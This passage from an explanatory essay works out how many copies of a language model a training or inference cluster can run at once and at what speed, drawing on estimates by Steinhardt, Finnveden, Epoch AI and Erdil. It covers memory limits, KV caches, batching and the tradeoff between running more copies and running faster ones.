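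This is a natural reading of what Steinhardt wrote, and it makes each calculation work on its own terms. But 1.8 million began as a number of years, and it became a number of copies without anyone dividing it by the length of a training run. Depending on which number of copies one chooses, the same total gives very different amounts of work per day:

| Copies at once | Speed of each | Years of work per day | Time to do 1.8 million years of work |
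|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 5 times human | 25,000 | 2.4 months |
| 1.5 million | human | 4,100 | 1.2 years |
| 1 million | human | 2,700 | 1.8 years |

(Steinhardt rounded the last daily figure down to 2,500.)

Hadshar's comparison with the world's software engineers depends on the first row. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* assumes that people work 2,000 hours a year and calculates that about 40 million people could do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. That is more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, and nearly the whole labour force of Germany. For the cluster from a 1.2-year training run, the same calculation gives between 6 and 7 million people, or about a fifth of the number of software engineers. This would still be a very large addition to the workforce, but it would not double the world's software engineering, as Hadshar suggests GPT2030 might.

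The conversion is easier for GPT-4 because its training duration is known. Steinhardt guessed that its training compute could do about 130,000 years of work at human speed. Training took 90 to 100 days, about a quarter of a year, so doing that work in the same period would take nearly four copies for each year of work, or about half a million human-speed copies running at once.

### Estimates that start from a rate

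Some estimates avoid the problem by starting from the speed of the available chips. In 2023, Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how many copies of a human-level AI the world could run shortly after someone trained one. He started from an estimate that the world's AI chips could do 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in total and assumed that people would want to use a quarter of that, 10^21 FLOP/s, to run human-level AI.

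To estimate how much compute one copy would take, he imagined the largest model that anyone could train in a year with the same 10^21 FLOP/s, using 20 tokens of text for each weight. If the chips do useful work only half the time, that model would have about 11 trillion weights. The same chips could then run it at about 23 million tokens per second in total, which is enough for roughly 500,000 copies running at 50 tokens per second each.

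The length of training also affects this estimate, but less than it affects Karnofsky's. If the imagined run lasted three months instead of a year on the same chips, the training budget would be a quarter as large and the model half as large. Each copy would then need half as many operations per second, so the chips could run twice as many copies. Karnofsky holds the training budget and model fixed, so training in a quarter of the time would require a cluster four times as fast, which could run four times as many copies.

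Finnveden called his figure a rough lower bound. If human-level AI needed a smaller model than he imagined, each copy would use less compute, so the same chips could run more copies. If it needed a larger one, nobody could train it until the world had more chips or had spent longer on training. By the same scaling rule, models trained on larger clusters could also run at more tokens per second on those clusters. The argument depends on that rule and on chips being usable for models this large. Because some chips might not be, Finnveden thought a quarter of the world's computing power was probably too high.

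Epoch AI's more recent *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses a real model. It estimates how fast the world could run Kimi K2.6, a later relative of K2 with about the same number of active weights. It counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The calculation is adjusted to match real inference tests and requires at least 35 tokens per second for each user.

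The number of copies depends heavily on how much each one reads. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second, enough for about 570 million copies at 35 tokens per second each. With 25,000 tokens of input, they could produce 6 billion tokens per second, enough for about 170 million copies. With 128,000, they could produce 500 million tokens per second, enough for about 14 million copies. Even 500 million tokens per second is more than 20 times Finnveden's 23 million, but his model had about 350 times as many weights as K2.6 uses for each token.

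This kind of estimate doesn't require a training duration, but it does depend on whose chips are counted, and other people are already using most of them. Epoch AI thinks demand at current prices could be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second, which might be more than the chips can supply for work with long contexts. All of the chips together could run the 570 million copies only if their owners turned away every other customer.

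In addition to his estimate of 1.8 million years, Steinhardt estimated the number of copies from the rate at which people use a model. He reasoned that if a million people are using a model at the same moment, its developer must have the chips to run a million copies. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023. Assuming a few minutes of text for each, he estimated that it produced about 50,000 person-days of text a day. If use grew about 20-fold, the developer would need to run about a million copies at human speed around the clock. This estimate is a useful check on the other because it does not depend on the training budget or the length of the run.

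### Adding up several years

The difference between a total and a rate matters even more over several years, because the rate keeps changing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If it grew at a steady percentage rate within each year, OpenAI had about 210,000 chip-years of computing in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025, or 1.1 million in total.

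Dividing by two gives an average of about 560,000 chips. OpenAI had less than a fifth of that at the start of the period, reached the average in about March 2025, and had three times the average at the end. An estimate of how many copies the company could run at once, if based on the two-year total, would therefore be right for only a few weeks. Research and training also took about half of the company's compute in 2025 and a larger share in 2024, so the amount left for running copies grew even faster than the number of chips.

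A chip bought in 2024 can still run copies in 2026, although the operations it did in 2024 can't be used again. Adding several years of chip sales and subtracting the chips that have worn out therefore gives the number in use, which determines how many copies can run now. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI (2026), which also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025.

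Efficiency also changes. A headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026 reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew only 2.6 times. The same amount of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before. If both trends continued for three years, and the chips could do one unit of work in the first year, they could do 4.6 units in the second and 21 in the third, for a total of about 27. Adding up the computing power and applying the first year's efficiency to all of it would give only 10 units, while applying the third year's efficiency would give 32.

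The distortion is larger for projections. Epoch AI projects that the world's capacity to run a model like K2.6 will grow by 3.4 times a year. If that continued for five years, about 70% of the work would be done in the last year. Dividing the five-year total by five would give 38 times as many copies as could run in the first year. The projection also assumes the same model throughout, but developers will probably have replaced it several times by then with models that cost more or less to run and can do different work.

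A total over several years is still right for some questions, such as how many pages AI could read by 2030. An estimator has to calculate each year's output from that year's chips and efficiency, then add up the results. To estimate how many copies could be running in June 2028, the estimator needs to know which chips will be available then, what share of them will be free for inference, and how much computing speed one copy of that year's model requires.

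## Checking that the chips can hold and feed the copies

Counting operations alone gave 154,000 copies for K2's hypothetical 100-day training cluster. That count assumes that chips do arithmetic as fast when running a model as when training it, but a processor can only work on data that has reached it from memory, and generating text requires far more data per operation than training does. An estimate of copies running at once therefore also requires checking whether the chips' memory can hold all the copies and whether it can supply data fast enough to run them at the stated speed.

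### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

During training, the whole text already exists, so the chips can process all the tokens of a passage at once, predicting each from the ones before it. After fetching a block of weights from memory, they can use it on thousands of tokens before they need the next block. In *AI*, a 2025 article about inference, Gschwind attributes part of the success of today's language models to this parallelism, because it keeps the hardware busy and makes large training runs affordable.

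A running copy works in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads its prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, as text is in training, so the chips can process all of it in parallel. In the second, called decoding, the copy writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Every token therefore takes a separate pass through the model, and the weights have to be moved from memory to the processors again for each pass.

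*Inference Arithmetic* works through an example with a model of about 69 billion weights, stored at one byte each, on hardware that can do 3,958 trillion operations per second and read 6.7 terabytes per second from memory. Reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes 36.6 milliseconds, limited by the speed of the arithmetic. Writing a single token takes about 10.3 milliseconds, because the hardware has to read 69.3 gigabytes of weights from memory. A lone copy therefore takes nearly 290 times as long to write a token as to read one, although both need about the same number of operations, and the processors are idle for more than 99% of the writing time.

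An estimate based only on arithmetic operations leaves out the time a chip spends reading the model's weights from memory. Todd's *How much AI inference can we do* compares two calculations for GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100 chip, assuming the model uses 280 billion weights per token. One chip could produce about 560 tokens per second if arithmetic were the only limit, but only about four if it had to read all those weights again for every token. Todd's best estimate of real performance, derived from published serving costs, was about 60 tokens per second.

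### Serving many copies together

Real systems generate far more than four tokens per second because they run many copies together in a batch. Once the processors have fetched a weight from memory, they can use it for the next token of every copy in the batch before fetching another. Each slow read of the full set of weights then produces dozens or hundreds of tokens instead of one.

In the example from *Inference Arithmetic*, a copy running alone could write about 96 tokens per second. With 64 copies in the batch, each step takes 12.75 milliseconds instead of about 10.4. Each copy slows by less than a fifth, to 78 tokens per second, but together they produce about 5,000, some 50 times as many as one copy alone. Averaged across the batch, writing a token now takes between five and six times as long as reading one, down from nearly 290 times.

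Even so, the arithmetic for those 64 tokens takes only about a sixth of each step. A larger batch would use more of the idle time and raise throughput, until the arithmetic took as long as the data movement. Todd's 60 tokens per second is about 10% of what the A100 could produce if arithmetic were the only limit, and he puts utilization in training at about 33%. On those figures, a cluster that trained a model would do less than a third as many useful operations per second when running copies of that model.

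### What each copy keeps in memory

Batching lets many copies share each read of the weights, but each copy also needs its own working memory. For attention, the model uses two lists of numbers per token in every layer, called a "key" and a "value". The model compares later tokens with the key, and the value holds the information they can take from the earlier token. These lists don't change once computed, so the system stores them in the KV cache.

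Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token. JAX's *All About Transformer Inference* (JAX is a software library for building models) points out that the work of writing n tokens would then grow with the square of n in most of the model and with its cube in attention. The cache avoids nearly all this repetition at the price of memory:

KV cache per copy = 2 × tokens of context × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

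The product includes a 2 because the cache holds both keys and values, though Gschwind gives it without the 2. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, and the cache stores eight heads of 128 numbers for each layer. At one byte per number, each token of context takes about 0.16 megabytes. A context of 1,500 tokens therefore needs a quarter of a gigabyte, and one of 128,000 tokens needs 21 gigabytes. At the longer length, the caches for three or four copies take up as much memory as the model itself.

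Some models shrink the cache by letting several heads share the same keys and values, and others, including the Kimi models, compress them. Kimi K2.6 needs only about 0.035 megabytes per token of context, roughly a fifth of the Llama figure, even though it has about 15 times as many total weights.

Memory capacity and bandwidth are closely linked. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of notes on the economics of inference, gives a rule of thumb that a chip should read its entire memory once in each step. If the step is shorter, the chip can't read everything it holds, and if it is longer, the chip has to read some data twice for the same token, with no benefit. For Nvidia's Rubin chips, 288 gigabytes at 20 terabytes per second gives a step of about 15 milliseconds, and the figure has stayed near 20 milliseconds for several generations of memory.

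At one token per step, that is roughly 50 to 70 tokens per second for each copy. At speeds a little below this, chips running at full bandwidth could feed about as many copies as they could hold. Real chips fall well short of full bandwidth, so at these speeds they could feed fewer copies than they could hold.

### The dispute over 1.2 million copies

In April 2024 these limits became the subject of an argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, argued that whoever trains the first human-level AI will at once have the hardware to run around a million copies of it. The example was Llama 3, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One H100 can run the 70-billion-weight version at about 2,000 tokens per second, and devrandom allowed each copy 40:

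2,000 ÷ 40 × 24,000 = 1.2 million copies

Jacob Cannell, the founder of a marketplace for renting computing power, agreed with the direction of the argument but objected that it treated operations as the main limit. Cannell replied that memory already mattered more, because every copy needs its own KV cache. If human-level AI took a model with 100 trillion weights, and each copy's cache were 1% of that size, a million copies would need on the order of 10 million chips.

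Someone asked whether a larger model would also need more chips for training, which would leave the ratio unchanged. Cannell answered that training can keep the processors busy with the many tokens of one text, while inference can do so only by running many separate copies, each of which needs memory for its cache.

Another commenter then pointed out that developers were charging about three to five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and put the true gap in throughput at 3 to 10 times. If generating output were very inefficient, it would cost far more. Cannell replied that these prices are averages over all customers, many of whom ask short questions that need almost no cache. If a single copy's cache instead filled a tenth of the memory, only about ten copies could share each reading of the weights, and a chip able to do 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one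 number would run at 1% of its peak. If the chip read prompts at 30% of peak, a fair price for output would be 30 times the price for input.

devrandom's throughput figure of 2,000 tokens per second already leaves a good deal of time for waiting on memory, since an H100 could manage about 7,000 if arithmetic were the only limit. But it assumes short contexts. At 50 copies per chip, a server with eight H100s would run 400 copies, with about 570 gigabytes left after storing the weights at one byte each. That is 1.4 gigabytes per copy, enough for roughly 8,700 tokens of context, so the 1.2 million copies fit with little memory to spare.

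A commenter on Todd's post reported running the same Llama model on eight H100s with longer prompts. The model read about 100,000 tokens per second but wrote only 3,200, or 400 per chip. This 31-fold gap is close to Cannell's hypothetical one. At that writing speed, devrandom's cluster would run 240,000 copies instead of 1.2 million. The commenter used standard software and expected a better setup to narrow the gap.

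Prices have since moved towards what Cannell described. In 2024 Cannell calculated that filling GPT-4 Turbo's context of 128,000 tokens to get 1,000 tokens of output cost about $1.25 for the input and $0.03 for the output. Developers now sell "cached input", which lets a customer reuse a stored KV cache. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Google's prices for Gemini 4 Carbon from December 1, 2026 are, per million tokens, $4 for input, $20 for output and $0.20 for cached input. Output still costs five times as much per token as uncached input, but when a copy returns to a stored context of 128,000 tokens and writes 1,000 more, the context costs 2.6 cents and the output 2 cents, so the stored context makes up more than half of the cost.

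Cannell's example of a model with 100 trillion weights weakens devrandom's claim less than it seems to, because the cluster that trained such a model would be enormous. With 20 tokens of training text for each weight, the training budget would be 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, about the same as Karnofsky's. Finishing in a year at 25% utilization would take about 150 million H100s. Their combined memory could hold one-terabyte caches for around 12 million copies. If the chips reached 30% of their peak bandwidth, they could read those caches fast enough to run a little over 4 million copies at 35 tokens per second, compared with about 5.4 million if arithmetic were the only limit.

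The number of copies the chips can feed depends on how large each copy's cache is relative to the model's weights. If each cache were 10% as large as the weights, the same chips could feed only about 440,000 copies, and if it were as large as the weights, about 44,000. Kimi K2.6 has a relatively small cache, since a context of 128,000 tokens takes 4.5 gigabytes, about 1% of the 500 gigabytes its weights take. A human-level AI that had to keep months of experience in its context could need a much larger cache, and the chips could then feed far fewer copies.

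### Epoch AI's model of a rack

Epoch AI based its estimate of how fast the world could run Kimi K2.6 on a calculation for a single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Together, the chips have 13.4 terabytes of memory, can read it at 576 terabytes per second, and can do 720 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers. The model's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes when stored in 4 bits each.

K2.6, like K2, is a mixture-of-experts model. Different tokens in a large batch use different experts, so the rack has to read nearly all the weights in every step. The first copy on a rack needs enough memory for the entire model, but each further copy with a context of about 8,500 tokens needs only another 0.3 gigabytes.

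For each stage, the model works out how long the arithmetic takes and how long the data movement takes. Reiner Pope made a similar analysis of a 72-chip rack on the Dwarkesh Podcast, splitting the time into work on the weights and work on the context. If B is the batch size, and every copy reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000, Epoch AI's figures in milliseconds are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
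|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Writing the answers | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 milliseconds is the time needed to read 500 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times, once for each output token, and it stays the same however many copies share the rack. The 0.5 × B below "moving data" is the time needed to read the KV caches, and it grows with every copy added.

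Prompt reading leaves the memory nearly idle and writing leaves the processors partly idle, so operators combine them. While the rack writes answers for one batch, it uses its spare arithmetic to read prompts for the next, a technique called chunked prefill. A full cycle then takes whichever is longer, all the arithmetic or all the data movement:

Cycle time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

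The two are equal at a batch of about 870 copies. Below that size the rack waits for memory, and adding copies raises throughput steeply:

| Copies in the batch | Cycle time (seconds) | Output tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 667,000 |

Beyond 870 copies, the processors are fully busy. The rack can run more copies, but they share the same total output, so each one runs more slowly. With 25,000 tokens of context, the processors become fully busy at about 130 copies, because the arithmetic needed to read a long prompt grows faster than the data movement does.

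Operators can also speed up writing with speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Each correct guess saves one reading of the large model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing at a given batch size and multiplies total throughput by 1.6 to 2 while memory is the limit. It brings no gain when the processors are fully busy.

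This estimate of a little over 600,000 tokens per second for a rack assumes perfect hardware. To make it more realistic, Epoch AI adjusted three numbers to fit 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same core design as K2.6. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. That lowers the rack's output to about 400,000 tokens per second.

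The corrected figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest tests used far fewer than 72 chips. Before the correction, the model overestimated the test results by a factor of five on average, but the bias was smaller at high throughput, so the correction for a full rack is much less than fivefold. *Entries for July 14, 2026* gives a simpler estimate of about 2,000 copies per rack at 64 steps per second, or 128,000 tokens per second. This is a third of Epoch AI's figure, but it assumes one token per step and so leaves out any gain from speculative decoding.

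### Longer contexts, fewer copies

At the end of 2025 the world had about 27,000 racks of GB200 chips and 21,000 of the newer GB300. The table spreads Epoch AI's world totals evenly over them and compares the result with the number of caches that would fit into a GB200 rack's memory beside the weights:

| Tokens read / written | World output (tokens per second) | Copies at 35 tokens per second | Copies per rack | Cache per copy | Copies one rack could hold |
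|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 / 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 11,900 | 0.3 GB | 43,000 |
| 25,000 / 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 | 0.9 GB | 14,000 |
| 128,000 / 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 300 | 4.5 GB | 2,900 |

A prompt 16 times as long cuts the number of copies by a factor of 40, because each copy has to process 16 times as many prompt tokens and attention takes more arithmetic per token when the prompt is longer.

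Memory capacity doesn't limit the count in any of these rows, since a rack can hold about four to ten times as many copies as it can run. In the last row, the processors spend almost all their time reading prompts, because Epoch AI assumes for simplicity that each request is a single exchange in which a copy reads 128,000 tokens from scratch and writes 1,000.

When an AI agent works through a long task, its context grows a little with each step, and the system can reuse the KV cache from the step before. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI hardware, finds that most of an agent's context can usually come from the cache, and that the share of new text shrinks as the session goes on. The saving depends on having enough storage to keep the cache while the agent waits for a program to run or a website to load. Agents also start short-lived helpers with fresh contexts, which have no old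 cache to reuse.

Epoch AI's fitted numbers give a rough count of how many copies could run if each held 128,000 tokens in its cache and did nothing but write. At 35 tokens per second, each step can last at most 28.6 milliseconds. The fixed delay takes 5 milliseconds and reading the weights takes about 3. In the remaining time, a rack running at 30% of its peak bandwidth can read about 3.6 terabytes, enough for the caches of 800 copies. With speculative decoding, it could serve more, up to the 2,900 that fit in memory. All 48,000 racks could therefore run between about 40 million and 140 million copies, compared with 14 million when each copy reads everything afresh.

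Copies can save further if many of them work from the same material. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora, 2025) describes training a much smaller KV cache for a given set of documents, such as a company's whole code base, and reusing it for different requests. It reports 26 times the throughput with no loss of quality. Such a cache takes time to train, so it is better suited to documents that thousands of copies consult than to one agent's private notes.

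### Kimi K2's training cluster again

Applied to the 100-day run, the rack model takes several assumptions:

- The budget covers only K2's pre-training, 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, spread evenly over the 100 days.
- The developer trained in 16-bit arithmetic at 25% utilization.
- The cluster consists of GB200 racks, whose peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is a quarter of their 4-bit speed, or 180 × 10^15 FLOP/s.
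- K2 runs as K2.6 does in Epoch AI's model, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit caches, and each rack reaches the average output in the last table.
- Each copy writes 35 tokens per second, and the developer uses the whole cluster to run copies.

The training run averaged 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A rack at 25% utilization supplies 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so the cluster has about eight racks, or fewer than 600 chips. The count of 154,000 is based on the assumption that the copies read almost nothing and keep their contexts short. For a fair comparison, the middle column below also includes 2N operations for each token a copy reads, and its last row includes the extra attention arithmetic that a long context requires.

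| What each copy does | Copies, counting operations only | Copies, rack model |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 written | 17,000 | 95,000 |
| Reads 25,000 for every 1,000 written | 5,900 | 29,000 |
| Reads 128,000 for every 1,000 written | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Keeps 128,000 tokens in its cache and only writes | 26,000 | 6,400 to 23,000 |

In the first three rows, the more detailed rack model gives the higher count because most of the work is reading. The chips read in 4-bit arithmetic, at four times the 16-bit speed, and reach 65% of their peak instead of 25%. The extra computation for attention offsets part of this advantage, and most of it at 128,000 tokens. In the last row, the copies do no reading and memory sets the limit, so the rack model gives the lower count.

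The count depends far more on how much the copies read than on the choice of method. The rack model's count falls by a factor of 40 from the first row to the third, while the two methods never differ by more than a factor of about six.

The number of copies also depends on how efficiently the developer trained, because less efficient training requires more chips, which can then run more copies. At 35% utilization, the developer would have needed a smaller cluster, which could run about 66,000 copies of the first kind. At 15%, it would have needed 13 racks, which could run about 155,000. The older chips that Moonshot AI actually used have no 4-bit arithmetic, so a cluster of them that trained K2 in the same 100 days would run perhaps a third to a half fewer copies in the first three rows.

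## Choosing between more copies and faster copies

If a cluster produced the same number of tokens per second at every speed, choosing between more copies and faster ones would be simple:

Copies × tokens per second per copy = throughput

Kimi K2's hypothetical 100-day cluster would produce about 3.3 million tokens per second if each copy read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote. The developer could run 95,000 copies at 35 tokens per second each, or 47,500 at 70. Doubling the speed of each copy would halve the number of copies and leave the total amount of work unchanged.

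Real hardware obeys this rule over only part of its range. Epoch AI's figures for a rack of 72 chips, before the correction for imperfect hardware, show where it breaks down:

| Copies on the rack | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 333 | 667,000 |
| 870 | 767 | 667,000 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |

The rule holds down to about 870 copies. Below that, the speed of the rack's memory limits its throughput. Cutting the number of copies from 870 to 100 reduces total throughput by five-sixths and makes each copy only 1.4 times as fast.

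To run copies much faster, an operator has to spread the model over more chips, so that each chip reads a smaller share of the weights. The number of copies then falls because each group of copies occupies more of the cluster.

### Steinhardt's rule

In 2022, a year before the GPT2030 forecast, Steinhardt worked out how much throughput an operator would lose by running fewer, faster copies. His rule is that one copy running k² times as fast can replace k³ ordinary copies, which reduces total throughput by a factor of k.

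The rule comes from matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's computation. Each chip holds an m × m block of weights and applies it to a batch of b copies, which takes about 2m²b operations. The chip also has to move data. The amount grows with m² for the weights and with m × b for the copies' inputs and outputs.

Suppose the operator divides both m and b by k. The arithmetic on each chip falls by a factor of k³, but the data movement falls only by k². If the two took equally long before, data movement now limits the speed, so the chip finishes in 1/k² of the time and its processors are busy for only 1/k of that time. Covering the whole matrix with smaller blocks takes k² times as many chips, and each group of chips serves 1/k as many copies, so a fixed cluster runs 1/k³ as many copies.

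With k = 2, one copy running four times as fast replaces eight copies, so the cluster does half as much work. Under the simple rule, the cluster could run two copies at that speed.

Steinhardt thought the rule would work for speed-ups of at least 100 times. His analysis left out the fixed delay in sending even the smallest message between chips, although he noted that this delay would eventually limit the gains.

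### The forecast of a year's work in three days

Steinhardt expected copies of GPT2030 to run at five times human speed by default. He wrote that a developer could instead run a fifth as many copies at 125 times human speed, so that 360,000 agents could each do a year's work in three days.

The speed-up from 5 to 125 is 25-fold, so k is 5. By his own rule, the number of copies should fall by a factor of 125, from 1.8 million to 14,400. Steinhardt divided it by only 5, which is the factor for throughput. The table shows what each version implies for 360,000 years of work:

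| Version | Copies at once | Speed (human = 1) | Time for 360,000 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 1.8 million | 5 | 15 days |
| Forecast's fast version | 360,000 | 125 | 3 days |
| Simple rule | 72,000 | 125 | 15 days |
| Steinhardt's rule | 14,400 | 125 | 2.4 months |

Each of the 14,400 fast copies would finish a year's work in three days, as in the forecast. But the cluster would have to run 25 such groups one after another to complete the work of all 360,000 agents. Completing it all in three days would require 25 times as many chips. If the work splits into separate jobs, the original slow copies would finish it sooner than the fast ones.

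360,000 years makes sense as the total amount of work. A training budget that covers 1.8 million years of work at the ordinary speed covers a fifth as much when the chips are a fifth as efficient. But the cluster takes 2.4 months to do the operations in that budget, whichever speed the developer chooses.

A cluster that trained the model in 1.2 years would be a sixth the size. It could run 2,400 copies at 125 times human speed, so it would take 1.2 years to do the 360,000 years of work.

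A speed of 125 times human thought was plausible on Steinhardt's numbers. He put human thought at 500 tokens per minute, so 125 times that is about 1,040 tokens per second. He had estimated that a large model spread across many of Nvidia's A100 chips could produce a token every 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1,400 per second. His estimate allowed 1.5 microseconds of fixed delay for each of 160 consecutive matrix multiplications.

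### Why delay between chips ends the gains

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, asked why providers don't serve models much faster if Steinhardt's rule lets them quadruple the speed for each doubling of cost. The main reason is the fixed delay. When several chips share a matrix multiplication, each produces partial sums, which the chips must exchange and add before the next multiplication can start. A standard model needs four such exchanges in every layer. Splitting the model across more chips shortens the work between exchanges but makes each exchange slower.

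Erdil's simplest version of the model, for short contexts, is:

Time per token = delay + the larger of (reading time, arithmetic time)

Delay = layers × 4 × 2t × (√n − 1)

Reading time = bytes of weights ÷ (n × memory bandwidth)

Arithmetic time = 2 × weights × batch size ÷ (n × FLOP/s)

Here n is the number of chips in a group, and t is the time a message takes to pass from one chip to the next, about 1 microsecond. The square root appears because the chips form a grid, and each exchange involves only one row or column. Results pass along that line twice, once to add them up and once to share the total.

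The best batch size is the one at which reading and arithmetic take equally long:

Best batch size = bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For an H100 chip, this is about 300 copies. Batching more copies than that slows every copy without lowering the cost per token, and batching fewer raises the cost per token without making any copy faster.

Putting the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model into these equations, with 16-bit weights and the best batch size, gives the following for 1,000 H100s:

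| Chips per group | Reading time (ms) | Delay (ms) | Tokens per second, each copy | Copies | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 | 76,000 | 6.7 million |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 | 38,000 | 5.9 million |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 219 | 19,000 | 4.1 million |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 | 12,000 | 2.7 million |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 194 | 4,700 | 0.9 million |

Going from four chips per group to eight is nearly as good as the simple rule predicts, since it halves the number of copies and makes each 1.7 times as fast. Going from 16 to 26 removes more than a third of the copies and makes each remaining copy 7% faster. Beyond 26, adding chips makes the copies fewer and slower.

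At the fastest setting, the cost per token is about three times the minimum that the arithmetic alone would require. The factor of three follows from how the two times change with the size of the group. Reading time falls in proportion to n while delay grows with its square root, and their sum is smallest when the delay is about twice the reading time. The chips then do useful work for about a third of each step. (In the Llama example the factor is 2.6, because 26 chips is still a fairly small group.)

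If this were right, operators could get nearly the highest possible speed very cheaply. Erdil calls the result unrealistic because the simple version assumes that chips can exchange any amount of data in the same time. In practice, a larger batch means more data in every exchange. An operator who wants high speed has to shrink the batch below 300, so each reading of the weights serves fewer copies.

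### What the full model gives for real models

Erdil's full model adds limits on how much data chips can exchange, the cost of attention, mixture-of-experts designs and more realistic delays. On H100s, each exchange has a base delay of 6.8 microseconds, and starting each piece of work on a chip adds about 4 more. The 70-billion-weight Llama model has 80 layers and needs 320 exchanges per token. These delays alone add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would cap a copy at under 300 tokens per second even if reading and arithmetic took no time. Steinhardt allowed 1.5 microseconds per multiplication, several times less than Erdil's delay per exchange.

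For each model, Erdil calculated the highest possible speed and also a balanced setting, which assumes that customers value a token much more if it arrives quickly. Both assume speculative decoding. Converted to the number of copies on 1,000 H100s, the results are:

| Model | Balanced: tokens per second | Balanced: copies | Fastest: tokens per second | Fastest: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 19,400 | 189 | 42 |
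| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 | 8,600 | 199 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 7,300 | 122 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 4,600 | 215 | 71 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 61 | 2,100 | 106 | 2 |

In the fastest setting, Erdil ignored cost and gave each group of chips a single copy, so the last column shows the extreme of the tradeoff. Doubling the speed of Llama 3.1 405B cuts the number of copies from thousands to about twenty. For Llama 3 70B, the cost of a million tokens rises from $0.27 to about $70, a factor of roughly 260 instead of three. An operator who gave up a little of that speed could serve many more copies from the same chips.

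Speculative decoding is the main exception to this steep price, because it produces several tokens for each exchange and each reading of the weights. If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, a round of g guesses yields on average:

(1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a) tokens

When a is 80%, which is typical of the model pairs Erdil tested, five guesses yield 3.4 tokens. The speed rises by less than a factor of 3.4 because the small model takes time to make the guesses. For Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, the balanced setting goes from 35 tokens per second to 71, while the cost rises only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. This is close to the simple rule that doubling the speed halves the number of copies.

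The simple rule also applies again when contexts are long, though throughput is much lower. Mistral Large 2 has 244 gigabytes of weights, and each copy with a context of 100,000 tokens has a KV cache of 36 gigabytes. The caches take longer to read than the weights once a group has more than about seven copies. Cutting a group from 70 copies to 35 reduces the data read at each step from 2.8 terabytes to 1.5, which could make each copy up to 1.8 times as fast. Running the copies more slowly in larger groups saves little, because the chips spend most of their time reading caches that the copies can't share.

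Larger models are also harder to speed up. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of this work, gives a rule of thumb that achievable speed falls with the square root of the number of weights and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Providers' speeds fit the square-root relationship well. Starting from 400 tokens per second for the Llama model with 8 billion weights, the rule predicts 135 for the 70-billion model and 56 for the 405-billion model. Erdil's figures for three generations of Nvidia chips fit the cube-root relationship. The top speed for Llama 3 70B rises only from 105 to 152 tokens per second between the V100 and the H100, although memory bandwidth more than tripled.

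At 500 tokens per minute, the 10^14 FLOP/s of Karnofsky's hypothetical AI would correspond to about 6 trillion weights in use for every token. By this rule, chips that run a 405-billion-weight model at 56 tokens per second would run a model that size at about 15 tokens per second, less than twice human speed. If so, a developer with hundreds of millions of slow copies could not use such chips to run fewer copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, the range in Amodei's essay. This estimate is a long extrapolation from one generation of hardware, and a mixture-of-experts model with the same total size could be faster.

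### The curve in the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its computing supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), calculates how a leading company might divide its chips between running more copies of a model and running faster copies. The calculation assumes a hypothetical chip specialized for inference, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. The model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each.

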